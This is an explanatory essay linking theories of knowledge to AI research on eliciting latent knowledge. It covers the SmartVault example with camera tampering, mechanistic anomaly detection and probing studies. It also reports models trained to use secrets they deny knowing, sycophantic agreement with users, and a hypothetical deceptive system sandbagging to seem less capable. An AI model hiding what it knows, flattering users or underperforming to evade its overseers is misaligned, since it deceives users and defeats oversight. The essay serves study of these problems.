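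Two other papers report very different results on reworded text, but they reworded it in different ways. Results on robustness to rewording therefore mean little without a description of the rewording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) replaced words, restructured questions, and translated them into another language and back. It reports that an "honesty direction" in models trained on wrong answers scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on the reworded ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) only added phrases such as "To be precise" before the answer, and its probe for correctness still scored 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions.

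### Proofs and other necessary truths

None of these conditions works well for mathematics, because nobody can describe a situation in which 7 + 5 isn't 12. Dretske left mathematics out of his definition, since a necessary truth generates no information. Sensitivity becomes too easy to meet, because on the standard logic any statement about what would happen if 7 + 5 weren't 12 is automatically true. Even a guess that 7 + 5 is 12 therefore meets condition 3. The guess is also safe on Sosa's version, since the belief is true in every case.

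Williamson and Pritchard do better by counting errors about other propositions. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The toss leads to the first belief, which is true, but the same method could just as easily have led to the second, which is false. Adams, Barker and Clarke instead adopt a logic in which a conditional holds only if its first part is relevant to its second. They can then say that a good teacher wouldn't tell her pupils that 7 + 4 = 11 if that were false, whereas someone guessing might. This sounds right, but it is harder to work out what a teacher would say if arithmetic were different than to ask what she would say about other sums.

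Suppose a 2026 model writes two long, valid proofs. It submits the first to a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, and relies on its own judgement for the second. Both theorems are necessary truths, so neither Dretske's definition nor Nozick's condition 3 distinguishes the two cases, but Williamson's version of safety does. If one in ten of the model's unchecked proofs contains a serious error, and the model is just as confident in those, it could easily have been wrong about the second theorem. If it believes a theorem only after Lean accepts the proof, a faulty proof wouldn't have convinced it.

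An extension of Dretske's account can capture part of this difference. Although the theorem couldn't have been false, the model could have written an invalid proof. If we hold fixed that the checker works, its acceptance carries the information that the model's proof is valid, and this information can cause a belief. His definition still doesn't cover the further step from the proof's validity to the theorem. The checker also verifies the proof only against the formal statement it receives, so if the model mistranslated the original problem, a valid proof may prove a different statement.

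### Six answers compared

The table applies the four accounts to six true answers, assuming the model has beliefs. "Yes" means the answer meets the account's condition, though for process reliabilism that alone isn't enough for knowledge. For sensitivity, we imagine that the fact had been different before anyone wrote about it.

| Answer | Information causes it | Process reliabilism | Safety | Sensitivity |
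|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely stated: Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surname-based: Angeli was Italian, judging by his name | No | Yes, if nine in ten is enough | Williamson: no. Sosa: depends on the fact | No |
| Once-stated: a birthday recalled from an obituary | Yes | Depends on the process | Williamson: depends on the basis. Sosa: yes | Yes |
| Inferred: City 50337 is Paris, judging by its distances | Yes, if they leave only Paris | No | Probably not | Probably |
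| Implanted but true: the year of the Roman bridge | No | Depends on where the process starts | Williamson: no. Sosa: depends on the fact | No |
| Lottery-style: this ticket will lose | No | Yes | No if a win is a nearby case, otherwise yes | No |

The information and sensitivity columns give the same answers here, but they would differ for Mary's thermometer. The "yes" for Paris in the first column depends on the channel condition that people publicly correct widespread mistakes about where a government is based. Anyone who rejects that condition should change the answer to "no".

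The surname-based answer is not sensitive, because the model would still have called Angeli Italian in the nearest situation where he wasn't. That situation changes as little as possible. For example, his parents might have moved to Vienna before he was born and kept their name. One might object that he would have had a different name if he hadn't been Italian, which would make the answer sensitive, but that changes more than is necessary.

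Reliabilism's verdict on the birthday answer depends on whether the process is retrieving a stored date, which is usually accurate, or answering questions about birthdays, which includes the dates the model invents. Williamson's version raises the same question. He distinguishes grounds for belief very finely, so he could treat recall and invention as different even if the model can't tell them apart. The answer is sensitive even if the model wouldn't have stored the birthday had it been different, because the model would then have guessed, and it would rarely have guessed this date.

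The inferred answer, "Paris", is probably sensitive, because the models that Treutlein and colleagues trained tended to name the city that a code name stood for. But it is unsafe, because the researchers could easily have given that code name to London, and the process is unreliable enough that a model might sometimes have said "Paris" anyway. On Dretske's 1981 view, failures with other code names don't matter if the distances produced this answer.

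The planted date fails Goldman's test if the process includes training, but it may pass if the process starts with the user's question. Williamson's version does not count the date as knowledge because the model would have accepted false claims from the same list, just as the model would misjudge an Argentine with an Italian surname.

On Sosa's version, the surname-based and planted answers are safe only if the facts couldn't easily have been different. The model's belief about the bridge's date is unsafe if a wet winter could easily have delayed the bridge by a year, but safe if the engineers were certain to finish on time. It would be strange for the model's knowledge to depend on the Roman weather when the trainer would have planted the same date either way.

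## What does it mean for a model to know more than it says?

A language model can give a wrong answer even though its internal states indicate the right one. Suppose a user confidently states the wrong year for a Roman bridge. The model has the right year stored, but agrees with the user because raters rewarded agreement in training. People might say that the model knows the year but isn't saying it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report what it knows in this sense, even when nobody can check its answers. This problem is now usually called ELK.

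### The diamond in the vault

Their main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's doors, locks and other machinery, while the owner watches the room through a camera. The central part of the system is a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video that model would score highly.

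Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might use the doors ingeniously to trap a thief. Another might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and let the thief leave with the real one. Both predicted videos show a diamond on its pedestal, so a search that uses only the videos has no basis for choosing the first sequence over the second.

But the predictor seems to distinguish the diamond from a picture of it, since it could hardly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft unless something in its computation reflected the picture in front of the lens. More cameras would help for a while, but a system that searches through enough plans may find one that makes them all show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues instead wanted to ask the model directly.

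They therefore added a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. For example, they could let a weak AI operate the vault, so any tampering is obvious. They then have to hope that the reporter also answers correctly when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

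### Two reporters with the same score

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and a human observer each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The observer has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor may have no such variable, and may instead have one for what occupies each point in space. Training could produce either of two reporters:

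- The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and converts the result into the observer's terms.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what the observer would conclude from them.

The two give the same answers whenever the observer is right, so they get the same penalty in training. If the observer ever makes a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

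Christiano and colleagues searched for a better training method through a game in which one side proposes a method and the other describes a possible model that would make it fail. One proposal was to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible with the ideas people already have. The second kind of reporter would still miss tampering based on physics that nobody understands.

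Another proposal was to penalise complicated reporters, because the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But if the predictor represents individual atoms, the dictionary entry for "diamond" could be longer than the model of human reasoning.

They also considered penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that reads the diamond's location should be able to answer sooner than one that works out what an observer of the video would believe. But a robber might first rig the camera so that it always shows a diamond, then take the diamond later if it is safe to do so. What the observer will believe is then settled before what will happen to the diamond. A reporter that answers as soon as either is settled will output "yes" and miss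 any later theft.

None of their proposals worked in every case they could imagine, which was the standard they had set. They still thought the problem might be solvable, and Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

### What the ELK report means by "know"

Christiano and colleagues often put "know" in quotation marks and didn't claim to have a formal definition. They did list features that together would strongly suggest that a model knows its answer is wrong:

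- The question is about something definite in the world, and the right answer is very different from the one the model gives.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words.
- The thing in question matters to the model's task, so that the best output depends on it.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with that thing, and the correlation is responsible for lowering the model's penalty.
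- On this particular input, the same feature earns the model a lower penalty than it would get if its answer were true.

They didn't regard these features as necessary for knowledge, and said they wouldn't know how to test for them in an arbitrary model.

The requirement that the correlation lower the penalty resembles Dretske's later account of the rat and the lever, in which a brain state comes to guide behaviour because of what it indicates. If a state lowers the penalty because it correlates with the diamond's location, training tends to preserve it. These criteria are less strict than Dretske's 1981 definition of information, because they allow the correlation to have exceptions. They also concern how the model performs its original task, prediction, so a model can know something by these criteria while its reporter gives the wrong answer.

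### What produces the reporter's answer?

Dretske's definition can be extended to the two reporters, although the ELK report doesn't describe them this way. Suppose the diamond is in place, the camera works, and either reporter would answer "yes". The direct translator's answer is caused by the states that indicate where the diamond is. The human simulator's answer is caused by the states that represent the video, so it would still be "yes" if a thief had left a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. If we treat these answers as expressing beliefs, both beliefs are true, but only the direct translator's is caused by the states that track the diamond itself.

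Researchers could in principle use a causal intervention to find out which reporter they had. They would change the states that indicate the diamond's location, keep the predicted video the same, and repeat the question. Only the direct translator's answer would change. But they would first have to find those states, and if they could reliably do that, they could read off the diamond's location without a reporter.

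The human simulator's answers might also be knowledge, not just the direct translator's. The owner of the vault, like the simulator, has only the video, and we would normally say that she can see on the screen that her diamond is safe. The simulator resembles someone who recognises a friend's coded knock. The knock carries the information that the friend is at the door unless a stranger might have learned the code, so we have to decide whether that is a relevant possibility.

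The vault example complicates this account because the predictor forecasts future events, and a future theft can't cause the predictor's present state. That state could still carry information about the theft if present facts, such as the robber's plans and the vault's actions, settled what would happen. This is a strong assumption, so it is simpler to consider actions the vault has already carried out and videos the camera has already recorded.

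### A hundred ordinary cases and one tampered case

Take 101 recorded cases. In 100 of them the camera works, and the diamond is in place in 90 and visibly missing in 10. In the remaining case, a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

| Cases | Diamond | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary | In place | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
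| 10 ordinary | Missing | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| 1 tampered | Missing | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The direct translator is right every time, and the human simulator is right in 100 cases out of 101. If developers train and test only on the ordinary cases, the two get the same score.

If all 101 cases are equally likely and we count tampering as a relevant alternative, then:

P(diamond in place | video shows a diamond) = 90/91 ≈ 0.989

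The probability that the diamond is in place, given the video, is below 1, so the video doesn't carry the information that the diamond is in place. The human simulator's "yes" is therefore never knowledge, even in the 90 cases where the camera is working perfectly.

If we instead treat an honest camera as a channel condition, only the 100 ordinary cases count. The probability is then 90/90, or 1, up from 0.9 before anyone looks at the video. The video therefore carries the information, and the human simulator's "yes" can be knowledge in those 90 cases. It still isn't knowledge in the tampered case, where the answer is false and the channel condition doesn't hold.

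The human simulator's "no" meets the condition on either choice, because the video shows an empty pedestal only when the diamond is gone. The employees' memos were similar, in that a memo naming Nancy left no doubt about who had been chosen, while one naming Herman left some. On Dretske's 1981 view, the same reporter could therefore know that the diamond is missing whenever it outputs "no" but never know that the diamond is safe when it outputs "yes".

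A camera's reliability may be stable enough to count as a channel condition in an ordinary museum, but not in a vault whose controller searches for actions that look good on camera. Suppose that during a robbery the controller evaluates 10,000 plans, of which 10 would stop the thief, 100 would fake the picture, and the rest would visibly fail. Only 10 of the 110 plans that look good protect the diamond, so the probability that the diamond is safe given a good-looking video is about 0.09. Even if tampering was rare in training, it is still relevant once the search begins.

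It may be reasonable to ignore hidden tampering during training if the weak AI could not have managed it. The human simulator's correct answers could then be knowledge during training and stop being knowledge when a stronger system takes over the vault, even though the reporter hasn't changed. This follows from Dretske's externalism, and the visitor who couldn't tell Jimmy from his twin was in a similar position. So a developer can't prove she has the reporter she wants by showing that its answers in training were knowledge. She needs one whose answers still carry the information when the camera can no longer be trusted.

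The direct translator is also accurate only under some conditions. It reports what the predictor's states indicate, and a sufficiently clever trick might fool the predictor too. Christiano and colleagues accepted that both reporters would then be wrong. They wanted the model to reveal what it has worked out, which doesn't guarantee that its answers are true.

### Carrying information, believing and knowing

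Suppose the human simulator outputs "yes" in the tampered case, and a researcher says that the model knows the diamond has gone. She could be making any of three claims:

- Some internal state of the model carries the information that the diamond has gone.
- The model believes that the diamond has gone.
- The model knows that the diamond has gone, because this information causes or sustains its belief.

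In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of online posts, Flint (2021) approached the gap between information and knowledge through physics, asking what it would mean for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed physical system. In the discussion of his opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), he explained why he wanted a test that doesn't rely on a system's outputs. If a robot vacuum cleaner had unexpectedly built a model of human psychology, its owner might want to switch it off. But she couldn't safely rely on its answers, or even on the bets it was willing to make, to find out whether it had, because a deceptive system might accept losses now to seem less capable than it was.

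One definition he considered was mutual information, the average measure that Harding and Yetman use. Nearly everything has a great deal of it. Light that has bounced off people and buildings slightly alters the surface of a rock it strikes, so the surface has mutual information with human affairs, but the rock knows nothing about them. Likewise, a video camera that records everything may store more information about a street than a resident does, though the resident is far better able to act on what she has seen.

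A commenter replied that the rock does have this knowledge, if we describe it in enough physical detail. Flint answered that he wanted to pick out what is both informative and ready for use, and conceded that this might stretch the ordinary meaning of "knowledge".

Dretske's stricter notion of information doesn't remove the problem, because a mark on a rock could make it certain that some past event happened. Dretske excludes the rock by requiring a belief. The mark isn't a belief, because no process gave it the function of indicating anything and it doesn't guide what the rock does. A researcher who finds that a model's activations carry information about the diamond has shown no more than we could say of the rock, and she must still show that the model uses the information.

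In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint tried to include use in the definition of knowledge. In one example, a go-kart's computer sees a right turn ahead and plans for it. If we froze the world and replaced the turn with a left one, the go-kart would take it worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, because it has already committed to going right. A go-kart that drives until it hits a wall would do equally well in both cases, even if it recorded all its sensor data. By this test, only the go-kart that plans has accumulated knowledge of the turn.

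Flint rejected this definition as well. He imagined a crew that draws an accurate map of a coastline, but whose ship sinks before anyone uses it, and thought it would be strange to deny that the map was knowledge. The map need not be a problem for Dretske's account. Map-makers gave it the function of indicating the coast, and it can have that function without being used, but only the sailors have beliefs. The vacuum cleaner is a harder case, since nobody assigned a function to its internal states. If a state never helped the machine do anything, Dretske's later theory gives us little reason to call it a belief. The vacuum cleaner's owner would still have reason to worry, since a later update might connect the state to the machine's behaviour.

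The predictor in the vault is a better candidate for having beliefs than the rock, since its states help produce the predicted video. But those states may not amount to a belief about the diamond. Suppose the predictor only tracks what is at each point in space. Together, its states carry the information that the diamond is in the robber's pack, much as a glance around a room can carry the information that 28 people are there without producing that belief. If no state of the predictor responds to what all the arrangements with a diamond in a pack have in common, the predictor may have no belief about where the diamond is. The direct translator would then be forming a belief from the predictor's information rather than reporting an existing one.

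"Latent knowledge" can mean either a belief that the model's answers don't express or information the model has from which further computation could produce the right answer. The distinction probably matters little to the owner of the vault, who wants to learn about the theft either way. It matters more to someone who accuses the model of hiding what it knows, because a model can't hide a belief it hasn't formed.

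### Did it happen for the normal reason?

In another example from the ELK report, Alice asks Bob what the capital of France is, and he says "Paris". Normally he says this because he remembers it. But suppose a tiny machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have remembered, and it computes the answer and makes his neurons produce the word. Saying that he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school would then be plainly wrong. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reporter to get this kind of question right, even if the reporter couldn't explain how the machine works.

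Christiano built on this idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Developers would collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is, and find out how the predictor's computation produces that appearance. The explanation might be that the camera receives light from an unchanging arrangement of atoms. When the predictor later predicts a video in which the diamond looks safe, they would check whether the same explanation applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same, but the explanation fails because the atoms have changed. It fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom, because the match then depends on someone having copied the diamond so carefully.

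Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while Christiano's version looks for unusual processing, so it can flag a familiar input and pass a strange one that the model handles in the normal way.

In practice, there may be many reasons why a diamond appears safe. Suppose there are N separate ones with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and the developers don't know which are bad but are confident that the bad ones make up at most a small share, ε, of the total. A set S of reasons is then "plausibly good" if:

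sum of p over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

The method raises an alarm if any plausibly good set fails to explain the new case. In the example with 101 cases, the video shows a diamond 91 times, once because of tampering. If ε is 0.02, a plausibly good set can leave tampering out, because the other 90 cases are 98.9% of the 91, and the method flags tampering. If ε is 0.005, every plausibly good set must include tampering, so the method does not flag it. However, a higher ε can cause false alarms. If one of the 90 good cases involved a rare but genuine defence, the method with ε at 0.02 would flag that defence too.

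Christiano's proposal has a more serious problem with defences that never appeared in training. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a new way of stopping a thief looks as abnormal as a faked picture. To tell them apart, Christiano suggested using two instruments, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence works, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe, so its safety is their common cause. When a thief fakes both readings, their only common cause is the thief. Christiano thought this might work but set it aside until he had a better account of what an explanation is.

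Like Dretske, Christiano considers what produced an output as well as whether it is right. But a normal cause isn't always informative. If a model normally infers nationality from surnames, an answer based on a surname passes Christiano's test and fails Dretske's. Conversely, Dretske lets someone learn by a route they have never used before, as when the gullible man saw the elephants for himself, whereas Christiano's test would flag a new route as suspect. The two fit together better if we treat Christiano's test as a way to monitor channel conditions. It can alert developers that an assumption they made in training, such as that the camera is accurate, may no longer hold.

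Christiano's test also relies on the notion of explaining a model's behaviour, which is about as hard to define as a "deviant" causal chain. In 2022 he acknowledged that he had no adequate account of what such an explanation is. About a third of the Alignment Research Center's work at the time was on finding one. He also thought there was a good chance that, even with a definition, nobody could find the necessary explanations for real models.

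Other researchers have tested simpler versions that don't require a full theory of explanation. The EleutherAI *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes methods that estimate how much individual activations contribute to an output. None consistently beat simpler methods that use only the activations themselves. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, tested detectors on models trained to behave differently in certain circumstances. Some worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. As of 2025, then, researchers had no general method, and these results can't show how well such detectors would work on the larger models of 2026.

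### Does ELK need a theory of knowledge?

Christiano and colleagues saw avoiding "thorny philosophical questions about the nature of knowledge" as an advantage of their approach. Every training method they examined failed in some case where the model clearly knew better. For example, a model might predict a video by working out that a thief will rig the camera, while its reporter answers that nothing was stolen. A method that failed only where it was debatable whether the model knew better would already be a great deal of progress.

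They also restricted the problem to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. If an AI system builds, atom by atom, something that looks like a strawberry, a reporter doesn't have to decide whether the object really is a strawberry. The reporter only needs to avoid implying that the object was picked from a plant. This restriction leaves many philosophical puzzles about concepts for later.

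This seems right for finding flaws in training methods. One clear failure is enough to reject a method, and the clear cases would come out the same under any reasonable theory of knowledge. Dretske's definition wouldn't have helped Christiano and colleagues find a better penalty for the human simulator. They couldn't even have used it to rule firmly against the simulator until they had decided whether tampering was relevant.

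But these cases are clear because Christiano and colleagues stipulated what happens inside the predictor. In a real model, researchers have only measurements, and must decide whether these show a belief or merely information that the model could have used. Recognizing clear failures is also not enough to establish that a method has succeeded. A reporter that answers "I don't know" to a question about the vault has failed if the model had worked out where the diamond was, but it may have answered correctly if the model had only recorded the information needed to work that out.

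## What have experiments on unspoken knowledge found?

Like the reporter in the SmartVault, an ordinary probe can learn only from cases that people are able to label correctly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They took questions such as "Are cats mammals?", completed each one with "Yes" and then with "No", and recorded a model's activations for both versions. They then searched for a rule that turned the activations into probabilities that obey logic. For each question, the rule's penalty was:

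penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Here p(yes) is the probability the rule gives that the "Yes" version is true, and p(no) is the same for the "No" version. The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a rule that gives 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

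Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten sets. Across the other five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to try to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual, not because it was imitating mistakes. The results therefore may not show that it knew the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

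### Truth, bananas and Alice's opinion

The penalty doesn't depend on which answers are true. It stays the same if the rule reverses every answer, and Burns and colleagues chose between the two versions by checking which was more accurate. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some rule that follows that property gets the lowest possible penalty. Suppose half the prompts end in "Banana" and the rest in "Shed". A rule could set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 after "Banana", and do the reverse after "Shed". Both terms of the penalty would then be 0 for every question, although the rule ignores the content of the questions.

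The proof doesn't show that a search would find such a rule, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. The label-free probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many runs of the method separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt gave the opinion of Alice, supposedly an expert on reviews, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer, rather than her opinion itself.

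Probes trained on correct labels still worked well in these experiments, so the activations still reflected the reviews. The label-free method could not distinguish the model's own view from other consistent patterns. A reading that is right 71% of the time leaves plenty of doubt, so the evidence supports the claim that models carry information about the right answers only in the loose, statistical sense, and it doesn't show that models believe those answers.

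### When the probe does the work itself

Labels determine which pattern a probe learns to detect, but they record what people know, not what the model believes. Training on labels can also teach the probe to work out the answer itself. For example, if a model is given "22 + 59 = 237", its activations preserve the digits, so a powerful enough probe could do the addition and classify the statement as false even if the model never checked the sum.

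In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials. They proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, which in their case meant predicting labels that they had given to words at random. A model has no reason to represent random labels, so they reasoned that any success must come from the probe. They then measured:

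selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

We learn little about the model from a probe that gets 95% of the real labels right and 90% of the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of probing methods, treats high selectivity, meaning a large gap between those two accuracies, as a sign that the activations encode the property.

However, the random labels may not isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that got 74.5% of them right, only about 20 points below its score on the real task, yet another test in the paper suggested that the method itself contributed little. It probably scored well on the random labels because activations preserve which word the model is reading, which helps with any task that gives each word a fixed label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020)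 argues that fixed labels make the control task too unlike the real one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

Memorising is less of a worry for truth probes, because researchers can test them on new questions. The bigger risk is that they rely on a shortcut, such as the style of the wrong answers in the medical exams that Mishra and colleagues used. A good control should keep the shortcut available while removing what the probe is supposed to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports such a control for probes that predict whether an internal state, copied into another run, will let the model solve a task. States from early in a chain of reasoning work more often, so a probe might do well just by recognising how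 early a state came. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. The average lead was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Even an ideal control shows only that a probe can extract the information, so testing whether the model uses it still requires a causal intervention.

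### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated what a model outputs from what is true. They trained eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 in all, to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a particular mistake when it named Bob. One set was about whether cities are in the northern hemisphere. For Bob, the models had to answer according to whether the city is east of Greenwich, which meant "yes" for Sydney and "no" for New York.

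The best type of probe, trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, scored 0.79 at ranking true statements above false ones. A baseline that stood in for Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and the corresponding baseline for Alice scored 0.87, so the probe recovered about 75% of the difference. For the hemisphere questions, it recovered 92%. Probes worked best on the middle layers, since those on later layers sometimes just followed the model's output.

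Not all of these impressive figures bear on Dretske's definition, because five of the 12 sets are arithmetic, which he excluded. The hemisphere questions are also awkward, because the prompt asked whether Bob *thinks* the city is in the north. If Bob confuses north with east, "yes" is the right answer for Sydney. The model may then be correctly predicting Bob's mistake, which is no more dishonest than a teacher predicting a pupil's.

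Mallen and colleagues also tested whether the states that their probes read affect the output. They took the direction in the activations that a probe used to separate true from false, and reflected the model's state across the average:

new state = h − 2[(h − μ) · w]w

Here h is the original state, μ is the average state and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A state that was three units on the "true" side of the average ends up three units on the "false" side. Directions found by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones affected the output far more than directions from two other common methods. But the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where Bob affected these probes' readings least. A probe that reads a state well has therefore not necessarily found one that the model relies on.

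A belief doesn't have to control every answer. A liar doesn't say what she believes, but her belief often shows in what she does elsewhere. If the state that marks Sydney as southern guides the model's answers for Alice, then on Dretske's later account training has recruited it for that job, and the model may still have the belief when it answers for Bob. The results from Mallen and colleagues give some support to this claim about belief, and stronger support to the claim that the models carry the information. The models may well have learned where Sydney is from good atlases, but the experiment didn't trace where the states came from, so it leaves open whether the models have knowledge.

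### Answers that never come up

Bob's mistakes were the result of special training. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for unspoken facts in three ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used about 1,700 questions about who married someone, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represents a musician. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they had the model produce about 1,000 answers, and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. They then measured how well different methods ranked the candidates:

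K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

One method used the model's probability of producing each answer, another asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct, and a third used a probe on the activations. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best method based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

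For example, the researchers asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number. Pairing each of the two correct candidates ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375. The probe ranked all eight correctly, for a K of 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge.

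This is a generous use of the word. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.465 probability of being correct, and "Volvo" 0.08. A detective who thinks each suspect is probably innocent doesn't believe the butler did it, even if he considers the butler the most likely culprit. The probe's probabilities may not match Gemma's confidence, but a correct ranking alone can't show that Gemma believes anything about the bus.

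The probe probably didn't work out the answers by itself. It was a simple weighted sum, and the researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, after removing any that overlapped with the test, so it had no way to learn from them who married whom. It could still have used a shortcut, because an answer the researchers added is the only one on the list that the model didn't write, and it might stand out for that reason. One could check this by also adding the correct answers to other questions, such as other people's spouses, and seeing whether the probe ranks those first too.

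The timing of the state is a more serious difficulty for the claim about belief. The probe reads activations that the model computes after someone has written a candidate answer into the text, so Gemma may have had no state that stood for the right answer while it was producing "BMW". Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but people in that position usually recognise the word when they hear it, and say so. When the researchers asked Gemma directly, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.98 probability of being correct.

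The experiment therefore supports the claim that the models carry information they don't express. It doesn't establish belief, and without an intervention we can't tell whether the models use the states the probe reads. The practical gain was modest. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and to 32.0% when the researchers made sure the correct answer was among them.

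### Facts that a model uses and denies

Evidence that a model uses an unspoken fact is much clearer in a study by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to rely on something while refusing to reveal it:

- One gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.
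- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that appears in neither its special training data nor its prompt.
- One follows an instruction that the prompt contains in a simple code, but won't disclose what the instruction says.

On tests that required the secret, the models did about as well as the original models did when told the secret. The researchers then had another language model guess the secrets. Clues from the secret-keeping model's activations consistently helped, but methods that used only its text worked best. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had earlier studied only the secret-word model and found both approaches effective (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025).

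These models are more likely than Gemma to have unspoken beliefs, because the secret shapes much of what they write. But they may not know the secret. The first model would assume that the user was a woman even if a man were typing, since nothing about the particular user produced this assumption. The assumption is like the trainer's unchecked date for the Roman bridge. The model could know that its user is a woman only if we could hold fixed that everyone who uses the service is a woman.

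The secret word is a different case, because the researchers made separate models for "gold", "moon" and "flag", each with hints that identified its word. If they had picked "moon", the hints and the model's behaviour would have been different. Information about their choice produced the model's state, much as it did for City 50337. It is less clear that this state is a belief, since having a word to give hints about may be closer to having a plan than to believing something about the world.

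The coded instruction comes closest to meeting Dretske's definition. The code is fixed, so the text in the prompt leaves only one possibility about what the instruction says. The model also followed coded instructions that it hadn't met in training, so it wasn't just repeating a memorised response. If the instruction had called for a reply in Polish instead of in capital letters, the reply would have changed accordingly. One might object that the model can follow an instruction without believing anything about what it says, just as a player piano has no beliefs about its roll of music. But if the model does have such a belief, the information in the prompt causes it, so by Dretske's definition the model knows what the instruction says.

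Researchers trained all of these models to keep secrets. The experiments show that a model can act on a fact it denies, but not how often ordinary models do so.

### States that are ready for report

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. "Global workspace" refers to a neuroscience theory that people can report and reason with a small part of what their brains do, while the rest is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe a mental image but has no access to the processes that keep her upright.

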